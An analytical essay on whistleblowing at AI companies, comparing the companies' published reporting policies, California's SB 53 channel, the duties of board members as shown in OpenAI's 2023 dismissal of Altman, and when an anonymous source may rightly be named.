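The five American companies differ widely in how much they reveal about their reporting systems. OpenAI (2026) has published the most, in a 13-page policy dated 12 January. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found in January that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. The table gives each company's latest known public terms.

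| Company | Who may report | To whom | Anonymously? | Who investigates | Complaint about the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, contractors and anyone else providing services | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | Yes | Usually Compliance, HR or security staff; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | No separate route |
| Anthropic (safety policy only) | Employees, directors and apparently outside research partners; other contractors unclear | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Unclear | No known separate route; complaints about the officer go to the president |
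| Google DeepMind | Google's staff and extended workforce | Google's general channels | At least about accounting | No published DeepMind process | Audit committee, for accounting |
| Meta | No published policy | No published policy | At least about accounting | No published policy | Audit committee, for accounting |
| xAI | Employees only, as of 2025 | Not published | Promised in 2025, absent from the 2026 framework | Not published | Not published |

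The entries on accounting follow from a federal law that requires listed companies' audit committees to accept anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing. Staff at Google and Meta can therefore complain without going through the chief executive, but only about those subjects.

OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. Its ban on retaliation does not cover "honest feedback or performance management", which leaves room for the subtle punishment that insiders told AIWI they expect.

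Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy because reports ran through the company's lawyers, who would also defend it. The 2026 version gives Compliance the central role, but AIWI still can't tell how independent that team is. Staff have no stated right of appeal. They may report to government authorities without telling OpenAI first, but the policy contains no similar promise about outside evaluators.

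Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. If the tester worked there, she could use it to report that a false figure had led the company to break those rules, but not an unrelated fraud. Anthropic has other internal policies for that, but had not published them by December 2025. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. A complaint about both executives would need to go to the board. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy.

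Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), so its staff rely on Google's code of conduct. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

xAI has become less explicit. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company explained that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. xAI (2025) then stated in its December safety framework that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The June 2026 framework, by xAI (2026), drops that statement and lists only "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of an incident. xAI may still run the same channel, but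 a prospective employee can no longer read the promise.

### The channel California requires

SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees responsible for critical safety risks can use it to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. The employee can receive these anonymously if the company uses an online inbox that opens with a code. Luskin, a policy researcher, criticises the Act's whistleblower protections overall, but in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) she calls the secure channel a step forward.

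Every quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company must leave that person out. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the directors without going through him, but the Act doesn't require an independent investigator. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or this exception, although the company may still apply all three in practice.

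The Institute for Law & AI also points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company dismissed her. Contractors have no right to use the channel, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

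CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide for lawyers, advises companies to have trained staff monitor the channel. Otherwise, a compliance officer who doesn't understand scoring programs might close the tester's report after the programmer assures him that timed-out runs are normal.

### Whether a good channel makes outside disclosure unnecessary

Companies can reasonably argue that reporting a problem internally reduces the need to go to the press. Their own staff can open the logs, understand the fault and fix it without exposing any secrets. If a tester's report leads the company to correct a 2% figure to 18% within a week and warn the customers who relied on it, she has little reason to call a reporter.

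But this assumes that leaders would fix the problem once they knew about it. OpenAI's process for safety concerns is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. If they knew that the true rate was 18% and launched the next model anyway, the process could have worked as designed and the public would still face the same danger.

A company could reply that executives have to make such decisions, and that an employee who loses an argument shouldn't get to continue it in the press. That is a fair reply when people disagree about a launch, but not when the company has published a figure it knows to be false.

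Outside reporting can also weaken internal channels. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, warns about a Justice Department programme that pays people who report certain corporate crimes. Whistleblowers can be paid only for information the department doesn't already have, so they have a reason to report to it before telling their employer. The SEC reduces this problem by treating an internal report as if the SEC had received it the same day, provided the whistleblower contacts the SEC within 120 days. A reward programme for AI could do the same. The threat of an outside report also gives a company a reason to answer internal reports quickly.

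Beri and Baker's data can't show how often internal channels succeed, because people rarely become well known for reporting a problem that their company then quietly fixes. Companies could provide this evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, how many lead to changes and how many of the people who made reports have since left. AIWI found no leading AI company that publishes such figures, although 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study publish some statistics on whistleblowing.

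Even an internal channel that fails can help an insider justify taking a concern outside the organisation. If the company tells the tester in three monthly updates that her report is "under review" but leaves the 2% figure online, she has a dated record that she gave the company a chance to correct the figure.

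## Board members and confidential information

Unlike the tester, a director with enough votes can respond to a danger by postponing a launch, correcting a published figure or dismissing the chief executive. But her legal duties make it harder for her to speak outside the boardroom.

### How a director's duties differ from an employee's

An employee's duty of secrecy comes mostly from a contract, but a director must keep the company's secrets even if she has signed nothing, because she is a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally on another's behalf. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, she breaches her duty of loyalty if she uses those secrets against the company's interests. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that she was still obliged to keep board discussions confidential,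 an obligation that former employees don't have.

Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. A director who hears that a safety figure is false and doesn't tell her colleagues may therefore be failing in that duty.

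Delaware law lets her inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to her position, so she can ask for the tester's logs and the managers' emails about them. But she can't release them on her own authority, because that power belongs to the board, which acts by vote.

Unlike the European Union's directive, American whistleblower laws mostly don't cover outside directors. California's general statute and SB 53 protect employees, which outside directors usually aren't.

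### Who benefits from the duty

Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors must serve its stated purpose. In 2023 OpenAI's board governed a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The difference became important after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. In a 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, who had been the chief scientist and a director, recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in that case. Her reply would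 have been bizarre from a director of an ordinary company, but it is at least coherent from a director of a charity, because the business is only a means to the charity's purpose.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Anthropic is one too. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI agreed with state attorneys general that its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because those people would gain from the public benefit. A director can therefore use the mission to argue more strongly in the boardroom for disclosure, but it doesn't entitle her to tell outsiders if the board votes against it.

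### How Sutskever compiled his memo

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent directors, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman. Much of what the public knows about their evidence comes from Sutskever's deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

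After Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and Murati's review of Altman.

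Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman.

The trial reports differ about how long this took. RTÉ reports that Sutskever testified to spending about a year gathering evidence, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Bloomberg Government's version fits the deposition better, because Sutskever said there that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but hadn't planned it, since it didn't seem feasible until the board's membership changed.

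Murati gave the material to a director, who gave it to other directors, so none of this was a leak. But Altman and Brockman were directors too. Delaware courts generally entitle every director to the same information unless the board has openly formed a committee without him or he already knows that he and the board are opponents. Openly forming a committee would have strengthened the other directors' legal position, but it would also have warned Altman.

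Secrecy also made the memo less reliable. Sutskever wrote in it that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, later said he had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Sutskever also named several colleagues in the memo as possible witnesses, but he spoke to none of those the lawyers asked him about. "It didn't occur to me," he testified. He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called the board's process rushed.

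Murati later gave first-hand support for at least one of the memo's stories. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she didn't believe him. In 2023 the directors could have asked her for a signed statement saying this, and asked the company's lawyers what they had told Altman.

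### What the board kept back

Toner gave her fullest account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (May 2024). She said that two executives had told the board in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman, and had sent screenshots. The directors then told almost nobody except their legal team, because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them once he found out. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples.

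More than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever signed the staff letter supporting Altman and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

The directors had good reason to protect the executives who had confided in them. Toner said that staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of him. One section of Sutskever's memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", so the board had been warned specifically about retaliation against Murati. The heading suggests that Altman knew about some of her criticism, but he may not have known that she had supplied evidence to the board. The directors had just made her interim chief executive, and naming her as a source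 would have made it look as if she had informed on her boss to get his job.

But their silence left staff with little reason to support the decision. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks* (2024) reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the board was wrong, though not unreasonable, to fire Altman, and that it owed employees and other stakeholders a clear explanation. Mowshowitz is far more critical of Altman but agrees that the board owed them an explanation. He points out that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, which gave them time to prepare statements and ask the two executives to go on the record.

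It's unclear whether an explanation would have saved the decision. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. Toner said that people inside the company heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or OpenAI's destruction, and that some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, argues that corporate governance tools will keep failing to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their missions, because stakeholders have too much power. If that's right, a good explanation might not have been enough, but a board still has to persuade the people who could leave, because it can't rely on its formal powers alone.

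### What the directors could have said without naming anyone

The four directors were a majority, so they could have authorised the disclosure of most company information, but they could not release themselves from a promise to Murati. What they could safely say therefore depended on how they had learned it. The table lists allegations that later became public through Toner, Murati and the memo.

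| Allegation | How the directors knew | Whom it might have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Their own experience | Nobody |
| Altman hadn't told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | Their own experience | Nobody |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Not public | Perhaps whoever corrected him |
| He lied to directors to get Toner off the board | From the directors he spoke to | Those directors |
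| He falsely told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Murati, through the memo | Murati |
| Executives described a toxic atmosphere | Private conversations | The executives who had spoken |

Toner gave the first four examples in 2024 without naming a confidential source. The board could probably have told staff the same things in November 2023, after checking the wording with a lawyer.

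The four concrete allegations might not have convinced anyone. Toner admitted that Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for a single incident, and Mowshowitz confirmed that Altman had withheld information about the launch and the fund rather than lied about them. At the 2026 trial, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Even so, employees could have weighed the allegations, which they couldn't do with a phrase about candour.

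The directors could also have said that colleagues had raised serious concerns. Toner and McCauley eventually wrote in The Economist that "senior leaders had privately shared grave concerns", according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. In November 2023, even "senior leaders" would have narrowed the sources to a small group, so "people who work closely with him" would have been safer.

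The directors' best option was to ask Murati before the vote which facts they could use and whether she would confirm them in writing. She might have refused. She publicly supported Altman's return that week, according to The Verge Today (2026). But the directors would then have known that they couldn't rely on her evidence in public, and could have looked for other evidence or waited.

The lack of an explanation also left room for rumours. Reuters reported that a staff letter about a research breakthrough called Q* had contributed to the dismissal. Toner called this "totally false" in 2025, but until then she had mostly avoided the subject because she didn't want to reveal OpenAI's work on reasoning models before the company did. Perhaps she could have denied receiving any letter without discussing the research, but reporters would then have asked what else she could deny.

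### How the sources became known

The executives' anonymity didn't last. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Murati's concerns had helped to motivate the board, and she played them down. Fortune (2025) named her and Sutskever as executives who had questioned Altman's suitability. Sutskever then identified her under oath as the source of the screenshots, and in May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched her recorded testimony. She said Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding whether Altman had misled his board.

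Silence still gave Murati some protection, because she and Sutskever had both left OpenAI by the time they testified. But sending the memo as a disappearing email didn't keep it out of court, and anyone who saw her name in its section headings could guess that the material came from her. A director can promise not to volunteer a source's name, but a court may still ask for it.

### A director's options

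Suppose the tester's report reaches a director through the quarterly summary that SB 53 requires. The director learns that the true rate is 18%, not 2%, and that the chief executive wants to launch the next model anyway.

She should first raise the problem at a board meeting and have her concern recorded in the minutes. This has few drawbacks, but it warns the chief executive, and a court may later order the company to hand over the minutes. She should therefore describe the fault in the scoring program without identifying who found it. If management doesn't answer by a fixed date, or gives an answer she can't check, she has good reason to ask for more.

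She can then demand an independent inquiry by a law firm that does no other work for management and has technical experts to recount the runs. She needs a majority to order one, and it costs money and may delay the launch. OpenAI held such an inquiry only after reversing Altman's dismissal. Its new directors hired WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever among others, and the company published a short summary rather than the full report.

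If her colleagues refuse, or choose an investigator who depends on the chief executive, she needs her own lawyer. The company's lawyers represent the company, whose interests may differ from hers. In December 2023 Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Separate advice is expensive, but companies often pay directors' legal fees. Sutskever thought OpenAI was probably paying for the lawyers at his deposition. A lawyer paid by the company can still be loyal to the director, but she should choose the lawyer herself and confirm that the lawyer represents only her, preferably before any vote to remove the chief executive.

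Resigning is justified when her vote can no longer change anything and staying would make her appear to endorse a figure she knows is false. By resigning, she gives up her access to records and her chance to protect the tester from retaliation. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must publicly describe the disagreement and file any letter she sends about it. An unlisted company can announce her departure without mentioning the disagreement. Her letter should state the fault and the date the board learned of it, so that her colleagues can't later claim they didn't know.

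A director can report to a regulator without resigning, and often should report before she resigns, while she can still answer the regulator's questions. State attorneys general supervise charities, so a director of OpenAI's nonprofit could report a departure from its mission even if nobody had committed a crime. Toner thinks reporting works best when the law also requires companies to disclose safety plans, which give insiders a specific commitment to point to. The director's colleagues may stop confiding in her if they find out she made a report, and she can't count on the laws that protect employees. But the federal trade secret exemption for confidential reports applies to directors too.

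Speaking publicly carries the greatest risk. The company could sue her for breach of duty. If she speaks anonymously, her colleagues may hunt for the source, as Hewlett-Packard's board did in 2006, when its investigators obtained directors' phone records. Speaking out would be justified only if the danger was serious, her evidence was solid, and a regulator had failed to act or couldn't act in time. Even then, she could tell customers that the true rate is 18% without publishing the logs, the tester's name or what her colleagues said in the meeting.

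## When an anonymous source may be identified

Suppose the tester tells a reporter about the 400 timed-out runs. He promises never to reveal her name, and his newspaper publishes the true rate of 18%. Three people might then name her: the reporter, who knows who she is; a blogger, who has compared the leaked notes with her old forum posts and thinks he has identified her; and an executive at her company, who has checked who opened the logs. They have different obligations to her, so a reason that justifies one of them in naming her may not justify another.

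### The reporter, the blogger and the company

The reporter got his story by making a promise, so he needs the sort of reason that would justify breaking any serious promise. He can also do more damage than the blogger, because readers would believe him at once.

The blogger promised the source nothing, but he still needs a good reason to hurt her, and he has to allow for being wrong. If he is 80% sure, he has a one-in-five chance of exposing somebody who never spoke to a reporter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Is It Unethical to Publicly Identify an Anonymous Speaker?*, a post on a law professors' blog, notes that naming an anonymous speaker is almost never illegal. The speaker may lose her job or receive threats, but knowing her name can also help readers judge her biases and notice when she contradicts herself. Those benefits matter more when readers have to take her word for something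 than when experts can check her claim by recounting 1,000 runs.

Unlike the other two, the company has to answer the source's accusation, which gives it some claim to identify her. But it can usually answer without naming her, and as her employer it has the most power to punish her. It may correct her facts, but it should not publish her name to frighten her colleagues, and the executives she criticised should not lead any search for her. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, told the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter about an executive he had helped to hire. They failed, and British regulators fined him £642,430, partly because the letter also criticised him and he should have kept out of the matter.

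### Why sources want anonymity

Whistleblowers want anonymity mainly because they fear retaliation. *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery*, an article from the National Communication Association, reports that the share of American whistleblowers who wanted to stay anonymous rose from 24% in 1980 to 58% in 2010, and that retaliation also increased over that period.

Naming one source can also deter others from coming forward. *Whistleblowing in public accounting* surveyed 122 auditors about three imagined cases of wrongdoing at their firms. They were significantly less likely to report it if they had to give their names. But their likelihood of reporting did not differ significantly between full anonymity and confidentiality, where the firm knew their names but protected them. People may behave differently in real cases, and a survey this small could miss a modest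 difference. Still, it suggests that a promise of confidentiality encourages reports about as well as full anonymity does, as long as people believe the promise, and each broken promise gives them a reason to doubt it.

Anonymity also affects how much we can fairly ask of insiders. *Pre-emptive Anonymous Whistleblowing* argues that people have a stronger duty to report severe dangers when they can do so without risking their careers. If so, insiders have a better excuse for staying silent when others tolerate the unmasking of anonymous sources.

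Martin (2015), in *Strategy for public interest leaking*, writes that anonymity keeps attention on the leak, whereas reporters often write more about a named whistleblower than about what she disclosed. A source who is exposed shouldn't lose her legal rights as well. Transparency International wants full protection for people who report anonymously and are later identified without their explicit consent.

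### What anonymity costs other people

When an unnamed employee accuses a manager of bullying, the manager can hardly answer the charge. An anonymous accuser may also have an interest readers would want to know about, such as a job offer from a rival. She also risks little by lying, since she can abandon a pseudonym and start again under another, while the person she named is left with a damaged reputation.

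These complaints came up in 2023, when an anonymous account called Omega published long critiques of AI safety organisations. Omega told readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, argued that this warning was not enough. It asked Omega to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and suggested that a small panel of trusted people could review such details for anonymous critics in general. Neither proposal requires the authors to publish their names.

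Anonymity can also hurt the source's own cause. Researchers quoted by the National Communication Association point out that named whistleblowers often seem more credible and can answer follow-up questions. These advantages may persuade the tester to identify herself, but they don't entitle anyone else to decide for her.

### Elliston and Sagar on giving one's name

Frederick Elliston defended anonymous reporting in *Anonymity and whistleblowing*. His *Civil disobedience and whistleblowing* (1982) compares whistleblowers with protesters who break the law, and asks whether both should act publicly or may withhold their names. Protesters often give their names and accept arrest to show that they respect the law in general. But a protester gets a trial, and the law limits her sentence. A whistleblower has a much better reason to stay anonymous, because her employer can dismiss her without a hearing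 and others in the industry can quietly refuse to hire her for years.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar takes the opposite view about people who leak government secrets. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics*, he accepts a leak only if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, and doesn't threaten public safety disproportionately. The leaker must also use the least drastic means and give her name, so that the public can examine her motives. His book on state secrecy has a chapter on anonymous sources, *Should We Trust Leakers?*

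Sagar makes an exception for "gross wrongdoing", according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013). His example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, where disclosure was so plainly in the public interest that a leaker's motives hardly mattered. In ordinary cases, where wrongdoing is only suspected, he wants to know whether the leaker is partisan or out for revenge. The reviewer finds this "a strange argument".

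Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, reply that Sagar overlooks the constraints on leakers. They think an official who must either leak anonymously or say nothing may leak anonymously when she has proper evidence and the public interest requires it. They put more weight on protecting leakers where the law doesn't protect them.

Sagar objects that unelected leakers override the decisions of elected officials. This objection doesn't apply to AI companies. Nobody elected the managers who left the 2% figure online, so the tester doesn't override a democratic decision by exposing it. Sagar's worry about manipulation does apply, since an engineer with shares in a competitor could time a leak to spoil a launch. But even if he is right that sources ought to give their names, it doesn't follow that other people may reveal them, just as a woman's duty to confess to an affair wouldn't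 give her neighbours the right to announce it.

### The Nonlinear dispute

Nonlinear was a small nonprofit, run by Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz, that supported AI safety projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone Infrastructure published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. He had spoken to between 10 and 15 people who had dealt with the organisation and promised most of them strict confidentiality. He concluded that two former employees had suffered badly there, with very little pay, isolation while travelling with the founders, and threats of retaliation if they complained. He named the founders but called the employees Alice and Chloe, and asked readers not to name them.

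Pace told readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. He also explained how far he trusted each source. People whose judgement he respected had vouched for Chloe. Several others doubted Alice's honesty, but she had readily shown him messages and bank records.

Nonlinear had asked him for another week to collect its evidence, and he had refused. In December Woods published *Nonlinear's Evidence*, a reply of more than 70,000 words, according to *Practically A Book Review*, a later summary of the dispute. Woods used contracts and messages to argue that many of the claims were false or misleading. For example, she said that Chloe had accused Nonlinear of refusing to put her pay in writing, although it had given her a written contract. She also said that Alice had accused most of her previous employers of abuse. Woods complained that people call a low-status person brave for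 telling her story but accuse a higher-status person of retaliation for doing the same. She still kept both pseudonyms.

Some readers wanted the two women named, arguing that other employers should know who had made the accusations. One LessWrong user posted their real names. The moderators deleted the comments and banned the user for a week.

In *Pseudonymity and Accusations*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2023) illustrated the difficulty with an invented case. Avery, using the name "Alex", accuses Pat of abuse, and Pat replies that Avery was the abuser. If Avery had spread the story privately, Pat could have publicly posted that Avery was lying. It seems odd that Avery can take away that option by publishing under a pseudonym. A strict rule against naming would also reward whoever accused first. But if accusers expect to be named, fewer real victims will speak. Kaufman tentatively suggested that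 a trusted person or group with no ties to the dispute should decide whether the pseudonym still deserved protection. LessWrong's moderators were poor candidates in the real dispute because they worked with Pace.

Commenters disagreed about who may name an anonymous source. Said Achmiz thought that accused people may name an accuser they can identify, since they could already retaliate in private, but that outsiders usually may not. Another commenter, River, thought an outsider was the better choice because the accused would seem to be taking revenge. Achmiz's argument fits quarrels within a community better than it fits AI companies. As he acknowledged, whistleblowers in industry also have to fear employers who had nothing to do with the dispute, and those employers learn whistleblowers' names only if somebody publishes them.

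Ben Millwood made the argument about later sources in a reply on Kerry_Vaughan's forum page. He expected the next whistleblower to remember only that people had exposed the last ones, and not to read hundreds of comments to find out whether there had been good reasons. Another comment on that page argued for judging the two women separately because, even on Nonlinear's account, only Alice had a history that might concern a future employer.

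The case for naming Alice or Chloe was weak. The founders knew who their accusers were, so they could defend themselves in detail. Readers could compare a contract with an allegation without knowing Chloe's surname. Woods had also published details about Alice's health and past, and naming Alice would have linked them all to an identifiable person. If Alice did pose a risk to employers, someone neutral could have checked the evidence and warned them in private. The founders' complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but the best remedy was to let them answer properly before publication.

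### A named person who vouches for the source

Lukas_Gloor, commenting on Kaufman's post, proposed that a named person with a reputation should question an anonymous accuser, check her claims and stake some of that reputation on them. This person would be accountable for careless checking, but not for every error. Without such a person, he thought, readers should give the accusation little or no weight. Newslaundry (2015), an Indian news site, similarly requires a named reporter to check the facts and take responsibility for the story, while keeping its sources' names confidential.

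Vouching partly answers the complaint that anonymous people can lie without consequences, because the voucher can be held responsible for a false story. Pace, for example, was heavily criticised for his methods. But his investigation shows that a voucher who has heard mostly one side can make weak claims look stronger than they are. A good voucher would list what they had checked and what the accused said in reply. In the tester's case, the outside biologist who checks the 160 answers could also confirm that the source had access to the logs.

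Some accusers will never find anyone to vouch for them. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators chose a milder response to anonymous accusations made without evidence. In a comment on *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, they said they would reply to these posts and remind readers that anyone could have written them.

### What American courts require

A company that wants to sue an anonymous writer can file a case against "John Doe" and ask a judge to order a website or internet provider to reveal the writer's name. Some companies have little interest in winning and drop the case once they know whom to fire. Courts therefore test the claim before ordering anyone to identify the writer.

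The best-known test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe*, a 2001 decision by a New Jersey appeals court. Someone had written on a Yahoo message board that Dendrite, a software company, was changing its accounting to improve its earnings and that its president was secretly trying to sell the company. The court refused to unmask the writer because Dendrite hadn't shown that the posts harmed it.

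In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councillor in Delaware wanted the name of a blogger who had written of his "obvious mental deterioration". The state's Supreme Court simplified the New Jersey test, requiring him to produce enough evidence to take the case to trial, except on points he couldn't prove without the name, such as whether the blogger knew the statement was false. He lost because the judges thought reasonable readers would take the posts as opinion.

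| What the person suing must do | *Dendrite* | *Cahill* |
|---|---|---|
| Try to notify the writer and allow time to object | Yes | Yes |
| Quote the exact statements | Yes | Not as a separate step |
| State a valid legal claim | Yes | Not as a separate step |
| Produce evidence for each part of the claim | Yes | Yes, except on what the writer knew |
| Show that the need for the name outweighs the right to speak anonymously | Yes | No |

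Suppose the tester had posted the 18% figure online herself, and the company sued for defamation. The company would fail either test, because it would need evidence that the figure was false. If it sued for breach of her non-disclosure agreement instead, the figure's truth would be no defence, and the company could probably show that whoever posted it had signed such an agreement. She would then depend on the last step in *Dendrite*, which lets a judge consider how much the public needed the figure. A court that followed *Cahill* strictly would skip that step. The company can search its own access records without a judge's permission, so neither test applies to that search.

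In 1982, Dan Cohen, who was helping a Republican campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate's old conviction for petty theft. The reporters promised not to name him, but editors at two newspapers overruled them because they thought readers should know that the story came from a rival campaign. Cohen lost his job the day the story appeared. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing, since the law that holds people to their promises applies to newspapers as to everyone else. He eventually received $200,000.

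The tester could probably use the same reasoning against the reporter if he named her, provided that his promise was clear and she had relied on it. She could win money, but that would not restore her anonymity. The ruling would give her no claim against the blogger, who promised her nothing.

### Six possible grounds for naming a source

**Consent.** The tester can release the reporter from his promise, but she has to do it freely. When American investigators wanted to know who had revealed that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA, they asked officials to sign forms releasing reporters from their promises. Anyone who refused would have looked guilty. Judith Miller of the *New York Times* would not rely on such a form and spent 85 days in jail in 2005, until her source told her personally that she could testify. If the tester's company asked all six people with access to the logs to sign a similar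 form, her signature would be weak evidence that she had agreed freely. The reporter should ask her privately whether he may identify her, and to whom. She might let him name her to a regulator but not to the newspaper's readers.

A deliberate lie can justify identifying an anonymous source. In 2017 a woman falsely told the *Washington Post* that Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, had made her pregnant when she was 15. Reporters found inconsistencies in her story and saw her enter the offices of Project Veritas, a group that secretly records journalists. The *Post* named her and published remarks it had agreed to keep off the record. Its editor argued that she had obtained that agreement in bad faith. This was a good decision because the deception was important news and the paper had strong evidence of it.

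Most cases are harder to judge. Suppose that 95 of every 100 anonymous accusers are honest and five lie, and that a reporter judges each of them correctly 90% of the time. If he named everyone he judged to be a liar, he would expose 4.5 liars and 9.5 honest people on average. He therefore needs much better evidence than a strong suspicion before naming a source. He also needs evidence that the source lied and wasn't just mistaken, since an honest tester can miscount. Usually it is enough to withdraw the claim, tell readers that the source deceived the newspaper, and privately warn any other editor she has approached.

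**A hidden financial stake.** Suppose the tester had bet that her company's shares would fall and hadn't told the reporter. Readers should know about the bet, but they don't need her name to take it into account. The newspaper could add that its source stood to profit from the story. The Minnesota editors could likewise have written that the court records came from someone supporting the Republican campaign. If the description would identify her, the reporter can ask for her consent, or withdraw whatever depends on her word and keep what can be proved from the logs.

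Under Kumar and Santoro's test, a whistleblower's intent is acceptable, even if she also has selfish motives, when she expects to risk more than she gains. A source who placed a large bet would probably fail. But anonymity reduces a source's risk, so a cautious person with a small bet could fail too. Failing the test is a reason to examine her evidence more closely rather than to expose her.

If a source who leaked a memo tells the reporter that he plans to shoot his manager, the reporter should tell the police and make sure that someone warns the manager. A promise to conceal who leaked the memo can't reasonably cover such a threat. The police need to know who made the threat, but the reporter can name him without revealing that he leaked the memo. Publishing his name would add little safety and might provoke him.

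Suppose the company wrongly dismisses one of the other five people with access to the logs. The reporter can say that this man was not his source. He should do this only for someone who has already been punished, because if he answered every such question, the company could ask about all six people and find the tester by elimination. Even one answer reduces the possible sources from six to five.

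In 1987, Oliver North, a former White House aide, complained to Congress that its members had leaked details of an operation to catch the hijackers of a cruise ship. *Newsweek* then revealed that North had leaked such details to the magazine himself. The case for identifying him was much stronger than it would be for a source who merely stayed silent, because he had used his anonymity to blame other people. Even so, *Newsweek* could have cleared Congress by saying only that its information had come from elsewhere.

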